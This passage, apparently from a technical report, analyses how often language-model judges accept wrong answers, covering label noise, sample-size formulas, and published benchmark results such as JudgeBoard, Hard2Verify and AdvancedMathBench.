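| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 75.6% | 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 65.9% | 48.2% |

On Omni-MATH, the final-answer checker seems to miss a third of wrong solutions, and the step checker seems to reject more than half of the right ones.

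The solutions in *ProcessBench* come from 2024 models, but newer models also reach answers that they don't justify. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which rates the style of models' proofs, found that Gemini 3 Flash gained the most qualifying solutions when only the final answer had to be right. These extra solutions lacked adequate justification.

Han and colleagues raised this problem in *Cliff*. During training, their judge and the answer-checking program agreed on 85% to 90% of solutions, and the program accepted a fair number that the judge rejected. Their experts marked mistakes only in solutions with wrong answers, so it's unclear how many of these rejections were justified.

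The judge's instructions should use the same definition of "correct" as the labels. Laddha and colleagues tell judges to consider only the final answer, which matches their labels. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells judges that a solution is correct only if it is logically sound and has the right final answer. If that prompt were used with final-answer labels, a careful judge would look too strict.

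### Right answers labelled wrong

Flawed reasoning behind a right answer mainly distorts right-answer accuracy. Wrong-answer accuracy suffers when right answers end up among the "wrong" ones.

Suppose a fraction e of the "wrong" answers are really right. The judge rejects the truly wrong answers at its true rate W, and the mislabelled ones at its false rejection rate, 1 − R. This gives

measured wrong-answer accuracy = (1 − e) × W + e × (1 − R)

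If 5% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, a judge that rejects 99.5% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones will have a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 1% = 94.6% on that set. A perfect judge would score 95%.

The formula can also be written as W − e × (R + W − 1), so the loss is e times Youden's J, and label noise makes good judges look more like bad ones. With 5% noise, the near-perfect judge loses 4.9 points, judge B from the previous section loses 1.9, judge A loses about 1, and a judge that accepts everything loses nothing.

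Noise can be far higher than 5% when a simple program labels the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such programs, reports that they rarely accept a wrong answer in maths but recognise only 86% to 93% of right ones. For general science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 maths answers that one widely used program had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a manual check of 200 of these confirmed all but one. The program had mostly rejected right answers because they contained ordinary words or differed from the key in formatting or notation, such as giving an interval where the key had an inequality. If these answers were used as a test set of wrong answers, a perfect judge would score only 61.5%, because it would accept the 38.5% that are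 right. Lists and written answers are especially difficult for such programs to mark. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based program accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct.

A program that misses few right answers can still fill the wrong pile with them if the student is strong. Let a be the student's true accuracy and c the share of right answers that the program recognises. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, then

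e = a × (1 − c) / (1 − a × c)

Suppose a program that grades a student's answers catches every wrong answer but accepts only 90% of the right ones. Of the answers it marks wrong, 9% are actually right if the student is right half the time, 29% if the student is right 80% of the time, and 66% if the student is right 95% of the time. The share rises because stronger students make fewer real mistakes, and at 95% the program's mistakes outnumber the student's.

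Better checking greatly reduces the number of correct answers labeled as wrong. Laddha and colleagues compare MATH answers in five ways and expect errors in only a small fraction of problems, though they give no estimate. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to compare final answers with the key, and experts then read the solutions. Fewer than 1% of the solutions with answers marked wrong had no error that the experts could find, and Zheng's team dropped these.

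Both methods can mislabel answers if the answer key is faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected model answers marked as wrong, 16.4% of which were actually right and had been mismarked because the key was incomplete or the comparison failed. They also say that wrong reference answers affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions with human labels for each step.

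The noise formula assumes that the judge treats mislabelled answers like any other right answers. That assumption fails if the judge is given the same faulty answer key that produced the labels, because it may then reject right answers and be scored as correct for doing so. If it rejects 80% of the mislabelled answers and makes no other mistakes, 5% noise gives a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%.

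### Balancing and matching

Many researchers balance a test set by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in *Cliff*, so that overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Balancing doesn't change the expected accuracy on wrong answers if they come from the same source as before.

The share of wrong solutions in a test set depends on whether the labels are based on the final answer or the reasoning. For Omni-MATH, *ProcessBench* includes 500 solutions with right final answers and 500 with wrong ones, but experts who read the reasoning labeled 241 solutions correct and 759 flawed. Over the whole benchmark, 65% of solutions are flawed.

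Even when a test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two may differ in ways that let a judge succeed without checking anything. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4, so length is a clue. The model that wrote a solution can also be a clue. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions in *Hard2Verify* are entirely correct, so a judge that recognised Claude's style and rejected everything it wrote would be right on 94% of those solutions.

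Matching removes some of these clues by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A judge that went only by how hard the question looked would give both answers the same verdict and score exactly 50%. The pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also match closely in wording, since GPT-4o kept most of the correct answer and changed one thing. Pairs of answers from two different models still differ in style. (Researchers could also show the two answers in a pair one at a time, to measure wrong-answer accuracy.)

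When the wrong answers are students' natural mistakes, pairing each one with a student's right answer to the same question means leaving out questions that the students always get right or always get wrong. The questions they always get wrong include the hardest ones. Planted errors avoid this problem because the right answer can come from the answer key.

### How many wrong answers are enough?

If a judge rejects a proportion p of n wrong answers, the standard error of p is √(p × (1 − p) / n). The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. Solving for n gives

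n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

The worst case is p = 50%, where a margin of 5 points requires 385 wrong answers and a margin of 3 points requires about 1,070. Fewer are enough when the judge is very good or very bad:

| True wrong-answer accuracy | Wrong answers needed for ±5 points | Wrong answers needed for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 |
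| 95% | 73 | 203 |

Only wrong answers count towards n, the sample size for wrong-answer accuracy. If 7.5% of a student's answers are wrong, collecting 385 mistakes takes more than 5,100 answers. Laddha and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 points for an overall accuracy near 89%, based on all 64,824 verdicts. But the strong student made only 60 mistakes on GSM8K, so the margin of error for wrong-answer accuracy there could be as large as 12.7 points.

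The formula is unreliable when measured accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a judge rejects all 50 wrong answers in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a judge with a true accuracy of 94% would do this about one time in 20. Comparing two judges takes more data than measuring one. With separate samples, estimating the difference between them to within 5 points takes about 770 wrong answers per judge in the worst case. Giving both judges the same answers usually reduces this number, because they tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

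All these figures depend on the wrong answers being independent of each other, and often they aren't. *Hard2Verify* has 780 wrong steps, but they come from at most 200 responses to 80 problems, and many are wrong only because of an earlier step. A checker can also fail in the same way on several answers to one question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. If a judge's errors were equally correlated, each group of eight would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent answers (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)), and 385 wrong answers collected in such groups to about 82.

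## How large is the gap in published measurements?

Published accuracy on incorrect responses ranges from 0% to well over 90%. Open models released in 2024 and 2025 have the lowest scores, but in one test some of the strongest models of mid-2026 also accepted more than half of the flawed proofs.

### JudgeBoard's open models

Bi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the student on easier datasets such as GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini on harder ones such as MATH and OmniMATH. The judges were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters and several with 70 billion or more. They saw no reference answer. These are some of the results on MATH algebra:

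| Judge | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers rejected (of 93) | Right answers accepted (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.9% | 53 (57.0%) | 95 (98%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.3% | 48 (51.6%) | 97 (100%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.5% | 37 (39.8%) | 95 (98%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.3% | 30 (32.3%) | 94 (97%) |
| Llama3-70B | 60.5% | 20 (21.5%) | 95 (98%) |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 3 (3.2%) | 96 (99%) |
| Accepts everything | 51.1% | 0 (0%) | 97 (100%) |

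The JudgeBoard table gives only overall and wrong-answer accuracy for MATH. The counts, the last column and the bottom row are calculations from it. The published percentages fit a test set of 93 wrong and 97 right answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B's overall accuracy of 0.7789 is then 148 correct verdicts out of 190, and its wrong-answer accuracy of 0.570 is 53 out of 93, which leaves 95 correct verdicts on right answers. (An appendix lists 93 right answers, but with 186 answers in total the percentages wouldn't correspond to whole numbers of verdicts.)

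The full table has 22 rows, three of them for Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. The judge accepted at least 97% of the right answers in 20 rows and 96% in the other two, while the number of wrong answers rejected ranged from 2 to 53. The ranking by overall accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many wrong answers each judge rejected, but ten extra points of accuracy on wrong answers add only about five points to the overall score. Mistral-7B's overall accuracy was 52.1%, only two correct verdicts more than it would have achieved by accepting every answer.

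The judges did better in the other two MATH subjects. Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected 82.5% of wrong answers in number theory and 79.3% in counting and probability, while Llama3-70B rejected 27.0% and 41.4%.

Bi and colleagues also tested the judges on five other datasets. The next table shows overall accuracy followed by wrong-answer accuracy for four judges:

| Dataset | Wrong answers in the set | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-72B | Mixtral-8x7B |
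|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 50% | 90 / 85 | 90 / 85 | 91 / 85 | 54 / 16 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 50% | 67 / 34 | 59 / 18 | 64 / 30 | 55 / 9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | about 18% | 87 / 54 | 85 / 36 | 87 / 50 | 82 / 11 |
| OmniMATH algebra (Olympiad maths) | 74% | 46 / 43 | 65 / 66 | 51 / 38 | 34 / 12 |
| GPQA physics (advanced science) | 62% | 43 / 11 | 41 / 18 | 38 / 2 | 39 / 3 |

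Mixtral-8x7B has an overall judging accuracy of 82% on ARC and 34% on OmniMATH algebra, although its rates of detecting wrong answers and accepting right ones were similar on both. It rejected 11% of wrong answers on ARC and 12% on OmniMATH, and accepted 98% and 96% of right ones. Overall accuracy was 48 points lower on OmniMATH because the student got most of the ARC questions right and most of the OmniMATH questions wrong.

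The four judges rejected between 16% and 85% of wrong answers on GSM8K, but none rejected more than 18% on GPQA physics. Across GPQA biology, chemistry and physics, Llama-3.3-70B rejected only one of 207 wrong answers and accepted every right one. Bi and colleagues write that the better judges are more balanced on hard datasets such as GPQA and OmniMATH. The Gemma models fit this description on OmniMATH, but no judge does on GPQA, where none rejected more than 28% of wrong answers in any subject.

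Some of the OmniMATH results for Qwen models are hard to interpret. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on right and wrong answers in algebra should give an overall accuracy of 50%, not the reported 46%. Missing verdicts would explain the difference if they count as errors in the overall score but are left out of the accuracy on right answers.

### Six judges with the same score

Six judges all have an overall accuracy of 0.85 on ARC-Challenge. Their accuracy on wrong answers is 0.21 for Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, 0.32 for Phi-4 and Llama 4, 0.36 for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.46 for Qwen3-8B.

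These figures also limit how many of the answers can be wrong. A judge's accuracy on right answers can't exceed 100%, so its overall accuracy is at most 1 − f × (1 − W), where f is the wrong share and W is wrong-answer accuracy. For Llama-3.3-70B this gives

0.85 ≤ 1 − 0.79 × f, so f ≤ 0.15 / 0.79 ≈ 19%

Rounding in the published figures could raise the limit on the share of wrong answers to about 20%. But the paper's main text describes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is impossible with these scores. The appendix replaces that description for ARC with counts of 28 wrong and 68 right answers, which would still make 29% of the answers wrong. The judges' accuracies on wrong answers are all consistent with 28 wrong answers, but the other figures in the table imply about 125 right answers, not 68.

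With about 125 right answers and 28 wrong ones, a judge that accepted every answer would score roughly 82%, only six points below the best judge's 88%. The 28 wrong answers are also too few to distinguish judges with similar rejection rates. Rates of 0.32 and 0.36, for example, differ by one answer. Qwen3-8B rejected 13 wrong answers and Llama-3.3-70B rejected 6, with margins of error of about 18 and 15 percentage points. Even this difference, the largest among the six judges, is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

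JudgeBoard's third measure, an Elo rating like those used in chess, doesn't resolve such ties. A judge wins a match when its verdict is correct and another judge's verdict on the same answer isn't. On OmniMATH number theory, Llama-3.2-3B is rated higher than Qwen3-14B (1003 to 953), although Llama rejected 8% of wrong answers and Qwen rejected 51%. Bi and colleagues warn that ratings can shift disproportionately when a test set has few right answers, and this one has 37.

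### Trivia answers with a reference

Judges do much better when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. *Judging the Judges* tested this in 2024 with 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Nine models answered them, and each judge saw the accepted answers. From the fitted values of Pc (how often the judge knows the verdict) and P+ (how often it guesses "correct" otherwise), one can work out approximate rates for judges not discussed above:

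| Judge | Pc | P+ | Implied right-answer accuracy | Implied wrong-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 74% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 98% | 90% |

The pattern is similar to JudgeBoard's. The judges differ by up to 24 points on wrong answers but by less than four on right ones. The paper also reports that the number of correctly accepted answers stays fairly stable across judges, while the number of correct rejections drops quickly among the worse judges.

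The researchers sorted one weak student's wrong answers by type of error. One question was to name the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. An answer with James I in place of Henry VIII names a wrong entity, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers with that type of error. The answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" is under-specified because it doesn't specify which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 33.9% of under-specified answers, and Llama-3 70B rejected 23.3%.

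Under-specified answers made up 37.3% of wrong answers, so they probably account for most of those the two judges accepted. Some of these acceptances arguably reflect a difference in standards, as many quizmasters would accept "Elizabeth". The paper's results for rarer errors are much less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 80% of answers with too few names and about 90% of those with too many, but these groups seem to have contained only 10 and 11 answers, based on the total of 405 wrong answers that fits the published percentages.

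The researchers also gave the judges fake answers that were wrong for every question. The judges mostly rejected answers that just repeated the question, but were less reliable when the answer was "Yes" or "Sure". Llama-2 70B accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers, although its agreement with humans on real answers was fairly high. A test set with only plausible wrong answers would not have exposed this weakness.

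### Feedback on faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, every program is wrong, and the judge decides whether a comment about the program is valid. In the prompt's example, a pupil should swap the values of two variables but writes "x, y = x, y", which does nothing. A model acting as teaching assistant comments that "x, y = y, x" would swap them directly. The judge sees the assignment, the program, a corrected version, the test results and the comment, and should call this comment valid. This report therefore treats the model that wrote the comment as the student, not the pupil.

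Jain and colleagues used 14 models both to write comments on 366 such programs and to judge those comments. Human experts labelled the comments written by six of the models and found 5,520 valid and 453 invalid in total. Of the invalid comments, 362 make incorrect suggestions and 91 refer to code that isn't in the program.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest wrong-answer accuracy of the judges, 53.5%, and the lowest right-answer accuracy, 83.8%. Most of the others rejected less than 25% of invalid comments and accepted more than 96% of valid ones. Across all the labelled comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates mean that it caught about 242 invalid comments and rejected nearly 900 valid ones.

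If the 453 invalid comments are independent, a wrong-answer accuracy of 25% has a margin of error of about four points. This is much firmer evidence than 28 science answers provide, but it all comes from one task. The same judge can behave very differently on other tasks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does on Olympiad proofs (below).

The judges also tended to miss the same errors. According to the paper's appendix, the 14 judges unanimously accepted 26% of the invalid comments (29% in a figure caption) and unanimously rejected only 2%. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same comment less than 2% of the time.

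A model's popularity as a chatbot was a poor guide to its ability as a judge. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the research centre behind the project, reports that models with high Elo ratings from human users could still be bad at rejecting invalid comments.

### Newer judges on Olympiad proofs

Nearly all the judges discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have closed the gap on some material, including some tests with mistakes planted in pupils' work, but results on proofs are mixed.

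In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*. The judge labels every step, and a solution counts as accepted only if the judge passes all of its steps. The paper publishes the average m and the harmonic mean h of the two accuracies, but not the accuracies themselves. Since R + W = 2m and R × W = m × h, the two are

m ± √(m² − m × h)

GPT-5's average of 89.69 and harmonic mean of 89.52 give accuracies of 93.6% and 85.8%, but not which one is for wrong solutions. The scores in the table below all fit a set of 42 right and 158 wrong solutions. GPT-5's scores fit only if it accepted 36 of the right solutions and rejected 148 of the wrong ones, so the higher figure is its accuracy on wrong solutions.

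| Judge on *Hard2Verify* | Right-answer accuracy | Wrong-answer accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.0% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.1% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 20.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 16.5% | 33.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged wrong solutions slightly more accurately than right ones, while GPT-4.1, released a few months before GPT-5, accepted four in five wrong solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 was in between. With only 42 right solutions, the margin of error for right-answer accuracy is as high as 12 points, so the small differences for GPT-5 and Gemini could be chance. The gaps of 77 points for GPT-4.1 and 81 points for Llama are too large to be explained that way.

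Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a similar share of right answers here (81%) as in *Beyond Consensus* (84%), but it rejected 90% of wrong answers here, compared with 53% there. One likely reason is the strict rule for combining steps. It gives a judge many chances to reject a long solution, and rejecting a flawed solution counts as correct even if the step the judge objected to was sound.

### University-level proofs in 2026

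The most informative test of more recent judges comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. Models wrote proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest, and experts labelled 888 of these proofs. They distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. Judges gave a verdict on each proof as a whole, and the results below average four attempts:

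| Judge on *AdvancedMathBench* | Right-answer accuracy | Wrong-answer accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 0.8 |

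The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The gap is under six points for GPT-5.5, 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude and GPT-5.2 have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Claude accepts 62% of flawed proofs, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude have about the same d′, the signal detection measure of how well a judge tells valid proofs from flawed ones, so GPT-5.5's small gap doesn't necessarily mean that it understands proofs better than Claude. Its gap is small because it applies a stricter standard, which also leads it to reject about one valid proof in five. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that it rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. GPT-5.2 has a much lower d′ than the other three models. It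 rejects a third of valid proofs and accepts a third of flawed ones.

These proofs are harder to judge than an ordinary sample. Kong and colleagues had another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof several times and kept mainly those on which its verdicts varied. The rates are therefore useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but a judge would probably catch a larger share of all the flawed proofs that models write.

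A judge can also reject a wrong answer without finding the error. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare the judges' explanations with the experts'. It agreed with human assessors on this task 96.7% of the time. When a rejection counted only if the explanation was also right, GPT-5.5's wrong-answer accuracy fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a faulty or incomplete justification. Claude's accuracy fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%, so GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 35 points to 20.

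The direction of GPT-5.5's gap depends on which proofs are in the sample. On two smaller parts of the data, it was better at rejecting flawed proofs than at accepting valid ones. On 94 proofs set aside to test a trained verifier, it rejected 80.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 63.2% of valid ones. On 91 proofs for qualifying-exam problems, where the explanation also had to be right, it rejected 63.7% and accepted 53.3%. Gemini and Claude remained lenient on those 91 proofs. Gemini accepted 99.5% of valid proofs and rejected 41.4% of flawed ones, while Claude accepted 96.5% and rejected 47.1%.

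### The same judge under different conditions

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. gpt-oss-120b rejected 79.7% of wrong solutions on *Hard2Verify* but only 38.7% on *AdvancedMathBench*. The two papers use different proofs, tasks and standards for a fatal error.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reuses the *Hard2Verify* solutions, allowing a closer comparison. It limits the share of correct solutions that a judge may reject and measures how many wrong ones the judge catches. With at most 5% false rejections, a single verdict from gpt-oss-120b caught 54.4% of wrong solutions. Under Pandit and colleagues' step-by-step procedure, it caught 25 percentage points more but rejected 12% of the correct solutions. GPT-5 mini caught 66.3% of wrong solutions without rejecting any correct ones, whereas in *Hard2Verify* it caught 82.9% but rejected 19% of the correct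 ones. The labels differ slightly, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives 37 valid and 163 invalid solutions for the reused set, but a difference of five labels is too small to explain these changes.

Limiting the rate of false rejections prevents a judge from scoring well just by being strict. The results on two other sets of proofs were poor. On solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university competition, gpt-oss-120b couldn't meet even a 10% limit, so it scored 0, the same as a program that accepts every proof. GPT-5 mini met the 10% limit and caught 63.1% of wrong solutions. On proofs for the First Proof problems, which come from research mathematics, each model caught about 43% of wrong proofs under the 10% limit and scored 0 under the 5% limit. The *Notes* describe both models as "deliberately weak", chosen to simulate problems beyond a judge's reliable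 ability, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best available judges would do.

### Finding the first wrong step

Finding the first error in a solution is harder than rejecting the solution. Applying the same calculation to *Hard2Verify* shows that GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of wrong solutions but found the first error in only 62.7% of them. It reported no error in 78.6% of correct solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 52% on both wrong and correct solutions.

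Results on the school arithmetic problems in *ProcessBench*, the easiest in the benchmark, show a similar gap. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) introduces a method that separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. Using this method, four models recognised 91% to 95% of correct solutions and found the first error in 68% to 81% of flawed ones, a gap of 14 to 26 points.

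In these tests, a judge can fail on a flawed solution by accepting the first wrong step or by objecting to a sound step before it, so a low score isn't always a sign of leniency. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, counts the two failures separately. It compares general language models with process reward models, which are trained specifically to score the steps of a solution. The language models tended more towards false alarms, and the process reward models towards overlooking errors. The gap on *ProcessBench* may therefore include solutions that the judge rejected for the wrong reason, which a plain right-or-wrong test would count as correct judgments.

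### Results that give only part of the picture

Other recent tests of proof grading don't show wrong-answer accuracy. In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that a model judge had accepted, and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model. The rest were wrong, but this doesn't show what share of all wrong proofs the judge caught. For example, if a judge accepts every right proof and 75% of the proofs it accepts are right, its wrong-answer accuracy is 67% when half of all the proofs are right and 96% when only a tenth are.

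Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had 20 models grade 48 Olympiad solutions from 0 to 7 points. People had made the solutions by planting errors that should lose a chosen number of points. Two human graders came within one point of each other on 85% of solutions, and they agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. This is evidence that the models grade less reliably than people, but it doesn't show that they miss more errors, because a model can disagree with humans by being too harsh as well as too generous.

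### Where the gap is reversed

The gap reverses when models write a program to check the work instead of reading it themselves. Yin and colleagues found this for all 19 models they tested. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second, behind GPT-6 Astra, and its programs were too strict, although it was the most lenient of the judges listed above for *AdvancedMathBench*.

Depending on the model, the programs explicitly failed between 57% and 100% of the valid solutions they did not accept, and reached no decision on the rest. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when checking an agent's calls to software tools, 40.2% when checking code, and 27.7% when checking the final state of a system. A program written in advance can easily require one particular outcome when several are acceptable, whereas a judge reading a finished proof has to find a reason to reject it.

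## Why do judges accept wrong answers?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why judges accept wrong answers. A judge may be unable to solve the question, it may follow the student's reasoning instead of checking it, it may tend to answer "correct" when unsure, or it may compare numbers in a part of the network that the right result hasn't reached yet. The verdict alone doesn't show which of these caused the error, so the useful experiments change one thing at a time, such as hiding the student's reasoning, and see whether the verdicts change.

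### The judge can't solve the question

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) states this theory in its purest form. A judge without a reference answer has to solve the question itself and check whether the student's answer matches its own. On this view, a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the student, and a reference answer should help most on questions the judge can't solve.

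*No Free Labels* tested the link between solving and judging. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 on maths and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict and had five of the models judge the rest. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

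| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Human reference, judge had been right | Human reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Comparing 0.46 with 0.16 isn't quite fair, because kappa depends on the share of wrong responses, which is probably higher for questions the judge got wrong. Comparing kappa on the same responses with and without a reference answer avoids this problem. The reference raised kappa by 0.12 to 0.23 on questions the judge had answered correctly and by 0.47 to 0.65 on questions it had got wrong. This is strong evidence that not knowing the answer makes judges worse. But kappa counts both wrong answers accepted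 and correct answers rejected, so it doesn't show that these judges were too willing to accept answers.

**Shared mistakes.** If a judge accepts a wrong answer because it can't solve the question itself, it must have reached the same wrong answer as the student. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions, using one set of questions with 349 models and another with 71. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with about 13% and 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

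The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, so some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement on legal questions, 87%, and attributes it partly to attractive wrong options. The cause makes little difference to judging. If a judge fails half of the questions that the student fails, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time when both fail, it will accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of wrong answers. If it chose randomly among three wrong options, it would accept 17%.

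Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that never reads the student model's work and accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. This judge overrated student models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) gives an example with a judge that does read the work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs that had to merge touching intervals, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped to score them. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch, and Opus cited this behaviour as its reason for giving a perfect score.

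When Gozel asked Opus to write the program itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its versions contained variants of the same misconception. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly despite being wrong. The experiment covers four small tasks, two of which were too easy to produce a gap between score and correctness. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, the experiment shows a stronger model failing on a task where it made the same mistake as the student and a weaker model did not make that mistake.

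Across nine benchmarks, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that the more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model being judged, the more often it accepted wrong ones. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Either shared mistakes or a preference for familiar wording would produce this pattern. The similarity measure compares the full text of the solutions, so it can't distinguish the two.

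**Inability to solve the problems doesn't explain leniency.** It can explain why a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, but not why the judge then accepts it. A judge that relied only on its own solutions would also reject many right answers, because it would often fail to reach them itself. In JudgeBoard, Mistral-7B accepted nearly every MATH algebra answer, right or wrong. To do this by comparing answers, it would have had to solve almost every problem the student got right and repeat the student's exact mistake on almost every other one, which is implausible for a model with seven billion parameters.

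Judges also fail on questions they can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that judges picked the worse of two answers on 14% to 37% of the problems they had solved themselves. Some of the multiple-choice questions counted as solved were probably lucky guesses, but guessing rarely works on MATH, where Qwen2.5-7B still picked the worse answer on 33.7% of the problems it had solved. Choosing at random would give 50%. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to models solving problems less well while judging than when they only have to solve them. The same thing happened when GPT-4 accepted the total of 295 dollars for the books.

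### The judge follows the student's reasoning

If judges follow the student's reasoning, they should accept more wrong answers when they can see it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave ten judges the same answers with and without the reasoning. On 500 factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, the student, Qwen3-8B, was right only 23.2% of the time. The paper reports false acceptances as a share of all answers, and dividing by the wrong share gives the usual rates:

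| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers rejected, reasoning shown | Right answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Right answers accepted, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42% | 26% | 94% | 94% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 81% | 43% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 91% | 56% |

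All seven weaker judges rejected fewer wrong answers when shown the reasoning. Since the question, answer and judge stayed the same, the reasoning must have caused the change.

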